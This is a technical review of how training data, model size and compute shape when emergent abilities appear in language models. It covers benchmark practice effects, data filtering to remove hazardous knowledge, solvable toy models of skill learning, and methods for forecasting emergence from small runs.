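*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how much the threshold changes when a model has practiced a type of question. In the paper, "training on the test task" means using training data that prepares a model for the kind of test it will face, without including the test questions. A developer can do this directly, by adding exam-style questions to pretraining, or indirectly, by choosing whichever data mixture gives the best test scores.

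The researchers compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each test: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests (30 million tokens) for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems (200 million tokens) for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between older and newer models was about half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

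To see what happened to the emergent jump, they tested the older models at several points during the extra training. They fitted a curve that stays at chance up to some amount of pretraining compute and then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

| Practice examples | Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3·10^22 | 63% |
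| 6,400 | 5.6·10^21 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1·10^21 | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6·10^20 | 95% |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of a 410-million-parameter one. This is much better evidence that the threshold moved than a comparison of two corpora at one model size, because it covers four amounts of practice and many models. The threshold changed similarly on GSM8K.

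The jump also became less abrupt. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with no flat stretch at the start. After 64,000 examples, the line fits almost perfectly. Models below 5.6·10^20 operations may still score near chance, but above that point accuracy rises steadily. In one version of their abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that emergence largely vanishes after the correction. In the published paper, they describe it as disappearing gradually, which fits the four rows of the table better.

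For MMLU, the practice probably taught the models how to answer multiple-choice questions, because thirty million tokens taken from other tests could hardly teach a model law, medicine and 55 other subjects. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored written-out answers instead of letters, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared without any extra training, and scores improved more smoothly with compute. On ARC and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer and older models did equally well with written-out answers, but newer ones were 11 to 12 points ahead when the questions used letters.

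All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the original jump, because the jump remained under the Brier score, as Du and colleagues had also found with a continuous score. Models below a certain scale evidently could not use the format. GSM8K is harder to interpret, because models can learn mathematics from 600,000 problems as well as the form of the answer, so the correction may have removed a real difference in skill.

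The practice examples were more relevant than ordinary web text, but not necessarily cleaner. A quality filter can also give models practice for a test if its developers choose it by the scores of models trained on the filtered text. Penedo and colleagues set their cutoff partly by results on knowledge and reasoning tests. To find out how much of a filter's benefit comes from practice, researchers could take the models trained on each corpus and fine-tune them all on the same questions before comparing them.

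### Small models trained on simple text

Some researchers have tried to make abilities appear in very small models by designing the training text to teach them. *TinyStories* (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate short stories limited to words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write several fluent, consistent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Ordinary models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words.

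This suggests that coherent writing doesn't need a large network, but the small models only had to write children's stories. A model trained on ordinary web text also has to learn court rulings, recipes and computer code. Smaller models could therefore write coherently partly because the task was easier. These results don't show whether cleaner text would make a 10-million-parameter model coherent on every subject.

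Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) ran a broader version of this experiment in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*. They trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters on simplified English text. Without worked examples, these models did various tasks about as well as models six times larger trained on ordinary text. But the tasks were also in simplified English, so again the required model size fell along with the range of language the model had to handle.

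Phi-1, a Microsoft model that writes computer code, did well on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that phi-1's developers had not simplified. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 50.6% of the problems, and a version with 350 million parameters solved 45%. Phi-1 was trained on about 7 billion distinct tokens of filtered code and of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on the exercises also made it better at using code libraries that did not appear in them, which the developers presented as an emergent property.

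The short exercises, each with a description and a solution, look very much like HumanEval problems. To check whether this explained the result, the developers deleted more than 40% of the exercises, including ones only vaguely similar to test problems, and retrained the model. It still beat StarCoder, a much larger code model. So copying can't explain the result, but practice with the same type of problem may still explain much of it. *Soft contamination* treats such overlap as a source of shallow generalisation, in which training on close equivalents of some test questions also improves a model's answers to other questions of the same type.

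These projects show that the model size at which an ability appears depends on what the training text covers and what the test requires. None of them varied text quality in small steps, so they can't show that an ability jumps as quality rises.

### Removing a subject

If adding the right data can produce an ability, removing it should take the ability away. The Chinese company Moonshot provided an example in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface and promised to publish the model's parameters by 4 November. To limit misuse of the published version, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

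| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The effect of the cuts should be measured against the version without them. The share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% in that version to 19% in the released model, which still kept more than four fifths of the gain over its predecessor.

The gain over Kimi K3 probably came mostly from other training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their training after pretraining, including much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes general skill at reading and writing code, which the model could practise without any text about attacks. The shared base may also have learned about cyberattacks during pretraining, before the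 cuts.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a stricter test because it filtered text about biological threats out of the data before pretraining its 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, but their unrelated abilities were not reduced. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. However, they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

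The difference from Kimi K3.1 Pro makes sense if the biology questions depended mainly on specialised facts, which a model can't work out from unrelated text. Hacking depends more on a skill that a model can also learn from many other tasks. Removing data is likely to work best when the knowledge appears in few places and nothing else in the training data can replace it.

The amount of training needed to bring an ability back also helps show what a model was missing. Older models rose well above chance on MMLU after practice on about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they already had much of the knowledge and lacked only the format. The filtered biology models had still not regained the ability after training on ten times as many tokens about the missing subject itself. To find a threshold, though, researchers would have to remove the material in stages,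 for example by training models on 0%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of it.

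## Are the three axes equivalent, and can one make up for another?

The thresholds described so far are hard to compare because they come from different networks learning different things. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) produces jumps in one small network along three axes: training time, the number of training examples and the number of parameters. It also derives formulas for where each jump should occur. Compute is not a separate axis, because the paper defines it as training time multiplied by parameters.

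### Five skills in one network

The network learns sparse parity, in which it has to tell whether the number of ones in a few positions of a string is odd or even. Nam and colleagues used strings of 32 random zeros and ones in which three positions mattered, and the network had to discover which of the 4,960 possible sets of three was the right one. A network can make progress by finding two of the right positions and still do no better than guessing, because the third makes odd and even equally likely.

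The researchers gave the network five such tasks, each with its own three positions, and added a label to every string showing which task to do. They call each task a skill. The skills are equally difficult but appear at different frequencies, which follow a power law:

share of skill k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

With α = 0.6, the second most common skill appears about a third as often as the first, and the fifth about a thirteenth as often.

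A real network is too complicated to solve exactly, so Nam and colleagues also wrote down a simpler model that has a ready-made function for each skill and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. That strength is the product of two parameters, which stand for the two layers of a real network. Each example involves just one skill, so training on one skill never changes the parameters of another, and the researchers could solve the equation for each skill separately.

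### A slow start and a fast finish

Along the time axis, each skill follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

strength = 1 / (1 + (1/s₀ − 1) × e^(−c × p × t))

Here strength is measured as a fraction of its final value, s₀ is the initial strength, p is the skill's share of the data, t is training time, and c is a constant that includes the learning rate.

The S shape comes from multiplying two parameters. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the size of each parameter sets how fast the other changes. Both start small, so both change slowly at first. As one grows, it speeds up the other, until the skill is nearly complete and little error is left to correct. If the model had a single parameter in place of the product, the skill's strength would start rising at once.

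Suppose every skill starts at 0.1% of full strength, and the most common one takes an hour to reach 50%. It rises from 3% after half an hour to 97% after an hour and a half. The second most common skill is still at 3% by then, because it appears a third as often and so takes three times as long. The fifth most common takes about 13 hours to reach 50%.

All-or-nothing scoring can't cause these jumps, because strength is a continuous measure of how well the network's output matches the right answer. Memorisation plays no part either. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) draws the same contrast between grokking and its own experiments. In those experiments, the network makes a single pass through fresh data, and its performance on seen and unseen examples starts out equally poor and then jumps.

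### Eight hundred examples and four hidden units

The simple model can learn a skill from one example because its functions are ready-made. A real network has to learn each function, which takes more of every resource. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with one adjustable number per axis. They fitted each number to a network that learned one skill, then used it to predict the behavior of a network learning five.

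For data, the fitted number was about 800, so the network learns a skill once it has seen about 800 examples of it. For parameters, it was about four hidden units per skill. Hidden units are the elements between a network's input and output, and each has its own set of parameters. The network uses its units for the commonest skills first. For α = 0.6, these rules give the following thresholds:

| Skill | Share of the data | Total examples needed | Hidden units needed | Training time, relative to skill 1 |
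|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1,350 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 4,100 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 7,800 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 12,400 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 17,700 | 20 | 13.1 |

To include 800 examples of a skill, a dataset needs a total of 800 divided by that skill's share of the data. The fifth skill is no harder than the first, but the dataset must be 13 times larger to contain 800 examples of it.

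The predictions matched the real network fairly well along all three axes. This is a meaningful test because the researchers had fitted the numbers to one skill, not to the five they were predicting. A small transformer also learned its skills at times that followed the predicted power law, but the researchers tested it only along the time axis.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Much of this account comes from earlier work. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, introduced the task with many parities and used it to explain how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently used pieces first, and their frequencies follow a power law. After n pieces, the average loss is

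L = a + constant × n^(−α)

where a is the loss that remains once the network has learned everything.

With five skills, the loss falls in obvious steps. If each unlearned skill contributes to the loss in proportion to its share of the data, learning the first skill cuts the loss to 41% of its starting value, the second to 21%, the third to 11% and the fourth to 4.5%. With more skills, the steps are too small to see. Michaud and colleagues used 500 parity tasks with α = 0.4, where learning the tenth most common task removes about 1.4% of the starting loss and the hundredth about 0.05%. Average loss fell along a smooth power law, while the loss on each individual task stayed flat and then dropped. They saw this along all three axes.

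The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted about 10 million tokens. Loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many pieces of knowledge, each learned at a different scale. They also admit that smooth learning may be a simpler explanation, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

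*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average hid. It also warns that a jump on one task doesn't prove that the network acquired a single piece of knowledge, because several partial changes could produce the same curve.

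### What a tenfold increase achieves

Along every axis, the model learns the most common skills first, but the resources needed for rarer skills grow at different rates. In the table above, going from one skill to all five takes 5 times as many hidden units but 13 times as many examples. Each skill needs the same number of units, however rare it is. But examples of a rare skill are mixed with many more examples of common ones, so the dataset has to grow faster than the number of skills.

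This is why the loss follows different power laws:

| Resource that limits performance | Exponent of the loss | With α = 0.6, loss remaining after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 25% |
| Data | α / (α + 1) | 42% |
| Training time | α / (α + 1) | 42% |

The last column leaves out loss that scaling cannot remove. Data and time share an exponent because both depend on how often a skill comes up.

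For language models, the difference should be much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083 on Pythia. If α has that value, ten times the parameters let a model learn ten times as many skills, and ten times the data let it learn 8.4 times as many. Nam and colleagues also calculated that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a network just large enough for the skills it has time to learn. By their formula, with α = 0.083, ten times the compute should go into a model 3.0 times larger, trained for 3.3 times as long. For real language models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each by a factor of about 3.2.

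That agreement may be partly luck, because the formulas require an enormous number of skills when α is small. With α = 0.1, even a simulation with 50,000 skills deviated from the predicted power law for time.

Measured exponents also often disagree with the theory. Kaplan and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.076, which under the theory implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. For training time on Pythia, the predicted exponent is about 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06. In their parity experiment, the measured exponent was higher than predicted, at 0.45 compared with 0.29, and rare tasks took less extra time than the theory assumes.

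*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which parameters and training time have equal exponents. It argues that this is closer to published results, but doesn't present the model as a complete description of scaling. The order in which skills appear is therefore better established than exactly how much each one requires along each axis.

### Sharper with data, more erratic with parameters

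Real networks differ from the solvable model in ways that matter for anyone looking for a threshold. With fewer than 800 examples of a skill, the model predicts partial learning:

strength = 1 − √(1 − d/800)

where d is the number of examples of that skill. This gives a strength of 13% with 200 examples, 29% with 400 and 68% with 720. The real network learned less than this from a small number of examples, and its strength then rose more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats the first few examples of a rare skill as noise among the common ones. If so, a small trial with a few examples of a new subject could wrongly suggest that the subject is impossible to learn.

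The model predicts a steady rise along the parameter axis. The first two skills take eight hidden units, and each of the next four units should add a quarter of the third skill. Real networks varied widely from run to run, and a few learned a rare skill in place of a more common one. Nam and colleagues think that the random starting values sometimes favour a rare skill. Michaud and colleagues also got noisier results when they varied parameters than when they varied data. This may be partly because all their data runs used the same model size and random seed.

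The difference along the time axis is less serious. Skills began to appear at about the predicted time but took longer to reach full strength, because the hidden units that make up a skill develop at different speeds.

### The scarcest resource sets the limit

In the solvable model, more of one resource cannot make up for a shortage of another. Parameters, data and training time each limit how many skills the network can learn, and the lowest limit determines how many it does learn. A network with 1,000 hidden units and 5,000 examples learns only two skills, because the third needs 7,800 examples, and doubling the number of units doesn't change this. A network with eight hidden units also learns only two skills, even with a million examples.

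So the same increase in data can cause a jump in one network and have no effect in another. Adding examples of the third skill produces a jump if data is the bottleneck. If the number of hidden units is the bottleneck, the curve stays flat, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that data doesn't matter for that skill.

Changing the mixture sometimes works when adding data doesn't. Suppose a developer raises the third skill's share from 10% to 20% and shrinks the others in proportion. The second skill falls to about 17%, so the third is now more common. A network that still has only eight units should then learn the third skill instead of the second. The dataset needed to learn the third skill also shrinks, from 7,800 examples to 4,000.

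This kind of limit is probably too strict for language models. Michaud and colleagues list it as a weakness of their theory because, in practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, so parameters and data can partly replace each other. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula allows for this, within limits, because it adds together the penalties for limited size and limited data.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which description fits better when distinct text is scarce. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million distinct tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best number of passes through the text, learning rate and strength of weight decay.

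Having less text raised the loss more for larger models, whereas the increase should be the same at every model size if the two penalties simply add up. A small model can't make full use of even the smaller dataset, so extra text helps it little, while a large model has the capacity to learn from it.

Xu and colleagues proposed a formula with a softer limit. If P is the penalty for limited parameters when data is plentiful, and U is the penalty for limited distinct data when parameters are plentiful, their formula amounts to

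L = E + (P^q + U^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, the penalties add up. As q increases, the smaller penalty matters less and less, until it has no effect. Suppose P is 0.2 and U is 0.3. With q = 1, the total is 0.5, and an unlimited number of parameters would lower it by 0.2, to 0.3. With q = 4, the total is 0.314, and unlimited parameters would lower it by only 0.014.

The formula fitted the 20 results with a typical error of 0.008, compared with 0.027 for simple addition. When Xu and colleagues used the three smaller datasets to predict the loss at 400 million tokens, the formula's error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for addition. The formula also fitted another group's experiments better. This is good evidence that parameters and distinct text can only partly replace each other, at least for small models that reread the same text. But the study measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the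 thresholds for particular abilities follow the same formula.

### When a larger network needs more data

A shortage of one resource can explain why adding another has no effect. It can't explain why extra parameters sometimes raise the amount of data a network needs. The experiments in earlier sections disagree about the direction:

| What the network learns | Effect of a larger network | Study |
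|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented people | Ten times the size is enough for facts 14 to 19 times rarer | Gu and colleagues |
| Rare artificial tasks in ordinary text | Learns them at lower frequencies | Huang and colleagues |
| Exam questions, through lower loss | Needs fewer tokens | Du and colleagues |
| Copying repeated text | No significant change in when the attention pattern starts to form | Aoyama and colleagues |
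| Judging film reviews | Needs more distinct reviews | Zhu and colleagues |
| New regression problems | Needs more training tasks, in the smaller of two models | Raventós and colleagues |
| Predicting sequences with unfamiliar rules | Needs about 390 rare tasks instead of 30 | Yan and colleagues |

The most likely explanation is that memorising helps with some of these tests and competes with the right solution on others. An invented person's birthplace doesn't follow from any rule, so the model has to memorise it, and a larger network can store more such facts. On a new regression problem, memorised training tasks hinder the model, and a larger network can memorise more of them before a general method becomes the better option. Varma and colleagues described the same competition in arithmetic.

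Copying fits neither group. It requires only a small mechanism, which even the smallest models in that study had room for, and memorising passages cannot replace that mechanism, so increasing model size made little difference.

This explanation has some weak points. The film-review result may depend on Zhu and colleagues' unusual starting parameters. Varma and colleagues' theory compares the efficiency of two solutions in a given network and doesn't directly predict how the threshold changes with network size.

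The competition may be weaker in ordinary pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only a few times. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it returns when distinct text is scarce, but that training methods can control it. A model with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million distinct tokens, reached a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay. With the stronger weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters reached a still lower loss of 3.35, although it had 14 parameters for every distinct token. Extra parameters therefore don't have to make generalisation worse, even when data is very limited.

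They also tried hiding random tokens in the training text, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised details. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 in the smallest model and about 0.03 in the two largest, which is consistent with larger models memorising more. Overall, hiding tokens helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. A better training method can therefore make up for some missing data, though this one could not make up for a large shortage.

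### Why longer training may not rescue a rare subject

In the solvable model, halving a skill's share of the training data doubles the training time it needs, but any skill the network has room for will eventually appear. If the data is the limit, only the number of examples of that skill matters, so a skill with a 10% share of 8,000 examples should do as well as one with a 20% share of 4,000.

Gu and colleagues' biographies were an exception to this rule. Even when each biography appeared equally often, recall rose steeply as biographies made up a larger share of the text, and training much longer at a low share didn't help.

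The two experiments differ in how much spare capacity the network had. Nam and colleagues' five skills needed about 20 hidden units, and the network in their data experiments had 1,000, so it had more than enough capacity for all five. The language model also had to learn web text, and if that takes up its capacity first, training longer with the same share of biographies in the data doesn't free any capacity for them.

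Huang and colleagues proposed another possible explanation, forgetting between examples. It can't be tested in the solvable model, because training on common skills never damages a rare skill in that model.

Longer training can also strengthen the wrong solution, as it did in Raventós and colleagues' networks trained on too few tasks. A developer who sees a flat curve therefore has to find out what is scarce before training for longer.

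### Varying every axis in one language model

None of the language-model experiments described so far has varied all the axes independently and measured where an ability appears. Gu and colleagues came closest. They varied model size, the mixing ratio, the length of training and the number of distinct biographies, but mostly one or two at a time. They didn't vary the quality of the surrounding text or the variety of tasks in it. Xu and colleagues tested every combination of model size and distinct data, but chose the number of passes separately for each combination, so tokens processed was not an independent axis. They tested abilities only on their largest model with their smallest dataset.

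In the parity experiments, Nam and colleagues changed one resource at a time and kept the others plentiful. This shows where each jump occurs but reveals little about what happens when two resources are both scarce, which is when substitution matters most.

A complete experiment with three values each for model size, tokens processed, distinct data, mixing ratio and task diversity would have 243 combinations. Running each with five random seeds would take 1,215 training runs, and three values per axis would still locate a threshold only roughly. Researchers could reduce the number of runs by first finding the approximate threshold along each axis and then testing combinations near those thresholds.

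## Can jumps caused by data be predicted before a large training run?

Developers can't afford hundreds of trial runs at full size, so they usually forecast a large model's scores by plotting the scores of smaller models against their training compute and extending the curve. This works only as long as the data stays the same.

Suppose a company plans two runs, each training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8·10^22 operations. A certain kind of chemistry problem makes up 1 in 100,000 tokens in one run's training data and 3 in 100,000 in the other's, and a model of this size needs at least 2 in 100,000 to learn it. One model will stay at chance on these problems while the other learns to solve them. A forecast based on compute would predict the same score for both models, so it must be wrong about at least one. Adding parameter and token counts to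 the forecast doesn't help, because those are equal too. Even pretraining loss, usually a better predictor than compute, would hardly differ, since these problems are a tiny part of the text.

The results of real runs of this size also differ, though by less. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained such models on three corpora, and their average scores on ten tests differed by up to 7 points.

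### Estimating the threshold by fine-tuning

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for the hardest case, in which every existing model still performs at chance. The method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task.

They begin with checkpoints of a small model and describe the jump as a flat line that turns upwards at some pretraining loss:

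score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's loss, B is the score at chance, and A is the steepness of the rise. E is the threshold, the loss at which scores start to improve. Because lower loss is better, a higher E means weaker models can do the task.

They then fine-tune each checkpoint on random samples of the task's training data, often as small as a few hundred examples. Fine-tuned checkpoints rise above chance at a higher loss than few-shot models, which get only a few worked examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data raises this threshold further. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar shift when they gave older models practice questions.

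Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with a formula they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. They fit all the constants together, giving the most weight to the smallest samples, which are closest to the few-shot case. To make the forecast, they set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

With invented values of k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8, and natural logarithms, the formula gives these thresholds:

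| Examples | Loss at which scores leave chance |
|---|---|
| 5,000, in fine-tuning | 2.30 |
| 500, in fine-tuning | 2.11 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.84 |

A developer whose small model has reached a loss of 2.0 could observe the first two thresholds and calculate the third. An ordinary scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.84.

The final step treats five examples in a prompt like five fine-tuning examples, although a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Snell and colleagues give no theoretical reason for this, but the forecasts changed little when they varied D, as long as it stayed below about ten times the number of examples in the prompt. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused, or it may bring out an ability the model already has.

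### Four tests of the forecast

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which all scored at or very near chance, and used the larger models to find the true thresholds. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and CoLA, a test of whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

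| Test | Predicted threshold (loss) | True threshold (loss) | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true value, the limit Snell and colleagues had set for success. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The limit is fairly generous, because Meta's 13-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models differ in loss by 0.1 nats. Both were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, but the larger one took 2.6 times as much compute.

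To test how early the method works, the researchers left out the later checkpoints. On MMLU, they could still predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to pass it. They note that OpenAI has predicted scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but on tasks where those smaller models were already improving.

The forecasts also depend on which examples are in the fine-tuning samples. Snell and colleagues drew two samples of each size. The CommonsenseQA forecast was off by 0.035 nats when they used only one set of samples and by 1.557 nats when they used only the other, an error large enough to make the forecast useless. Even with all the data, the true thresholds for MMLU and CoLA fell outside the method's 90% ranges, so a developer should expect more uncertainty than those ranges show.

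Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast assumes that Meta would keep using the same data, which it had reportedly not optimised for code. More or better code in the data could cause the jump at a much smaller size.

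Berti and colleagues survey other approaches. One uses finer-grained scores to detect progress earlier, but its tests only covered models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. Another predicts a difficult ability from early performance on related tasks. Forecasting is still unreliable in general. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

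### Predicting which corpus produces a jump first

A developer can use the method to compare corpora by training a small model on each. Snell and colleagues did this with two versions of OpenLLaMA. Version 1 used the public corpus RedPajama, while version 2 combined RedPajama with filtered web pages from RefinedWeb and code from StarCoder. To make the losses comparable, they measured both versions' loss on C4, a separate collection of web text.

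Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the researchers predicted that version 1 would rise above chance on MMLU at a C4 loss of 2.254 and version 2 at 2.311. The actual values were 2.226 and 2.318, so the method correctly predicted that version 2 would improve first, and both errors were below 0.03 nats.

This evidence is encouraging but limited because it comes from one pair of corpora and one test. Version 2 also used a different tokenizer, which changes what a given loss per token means. Improving at a higher C4 loss doesn't necessarily mean improving with less compute. A model that spends part of its training on code may need more operations to reach a given loss on web text, which could offset some of the advantage.

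The method probably works better for skills than for facts. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model stored almost none of the invented biographies when they appeared in its training data below the threshold frequency. Fine-tuning that model on questions about some of the people would not teach it where the others were born.

### Choosing data with small test models

Most developers use a simpler method. They train a small test model on each candidate corpus and choose the corpus whose model does best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this works by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The corpora differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates.

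When two corpora were compared, the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, judging by the average of ten multiple-choice tests. Guessing would be right half the time. Each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one, because the smaller models were also trained on fewer tokens. None of eight methods of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute.

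The success rate varied widely between tests. Very small models were enough to rank corpora on the easier ARC questions. On HellaSwag and two other tests of common sense, small models' rankings were not useful until compute passed a certain point, and then they improved steadily. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves ranked corpora better than guessing.

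Replacing accuracy with a continuous score sometimes helped. On two programming tests, including HumanEval, the small models solved too few problems for accuracy to separate the corpora. When Magnusson and colleagues instead ranked the corpora by the probability the small models assigned to the correct answer, about 80% of their decisions between corpora were right. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests, where predictions of accuracy stayed close to chance.

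A threshold can even make the better corpus look worse in a small test run. Suppose one corpus is ordinary web text, and another replaces 5% of it with a specialised source. Each fact in that source appears at a tenth of the frequency the test model needs to learn it. The test model learns none of these facts and sees less general text, so it scores slightly lower. Gu and colleagues estimated that a model ten times larger can learn facts more than ten times rarer, so the larger model would benefit from the specialised source.

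Reversals like this can't have been very common between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, or the 80% success rate would have been lower. But a commercial model can be hundreds of times larger than its test models, so a threshold is more likely to lie between their sizes.

Training settings can also change which corpus ranks higher. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with a version with more duplicates removed. Models with 125 million parameters did better on the original at one learning rate and better on the stricter version at a slightly higher one. A developer who uses the same settings for every corpus may therefore choose the corpus that suits those settings.

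Their remedy was to make the learning rate far smaller than usual. The effect of a very small update depends almost entirely on whether the training text pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the test text. With larger updates, the curvature of the loss also matters and can change how the corpora rank. Across 23 corpora, the rankings from small models with tiny learning rates correlated above 0.95 with those from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. This is a large improvement, but both rankings used loss, so the result doesn't show that the method can predict a jump in ability.

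*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also gives evidence for using small models. Researchers used them to select training text for a model with 760 million parameters, which then did much better on two language tests than models trained on random selections. The benefit began to shrink only when the small models used about a quarter of the large one's compute.

Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about small experiments that change the model, even at 4 million parameters. But they had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law, and they could see no law with only four. They also rely on the finding that models with equal loss have equal ability, which holds only if the training corpus stays the same. They conclude that research on data probably needs different techniques.

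### How much progress comes from better data?

Forecasters often combine hardware and methods into "effective compute". If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the compute, they count each operation as three. They can count better data in the same way, so the forecast depends partly on how much the data contributes.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that separates the effect of better data from the effect of better models and training methods. The researchers chose a typical public corpus and a typical way of building and training a model for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, models trained on the 2025 corpus reached a given score on a group of ten tests with one twelfth of the compute needed with the 2019 corpus. Improvements to the model and its training reduced the compute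 needed by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, since adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The largest of these runs used a millionth as much compute as a model at the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 operations. The researchers suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mixed text. They also argue that many improvements to models were valuable because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that can't be seen in small runs. The ten tests were also fairly easy. The Pile, a varied corpus with medical papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than a 2019 collection of web pages, probably because the tests hardly covered those subjects.

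Estimates for larger models are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It suggests that better data may account for most of this drop. The researcher Beren Millidge had argued the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), pointing out that the basic design of models hardly changed between 2022 and 2024.

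A competing explanation is that some improvements save more compute as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed key innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain at larger scales came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between parameters and tokens.

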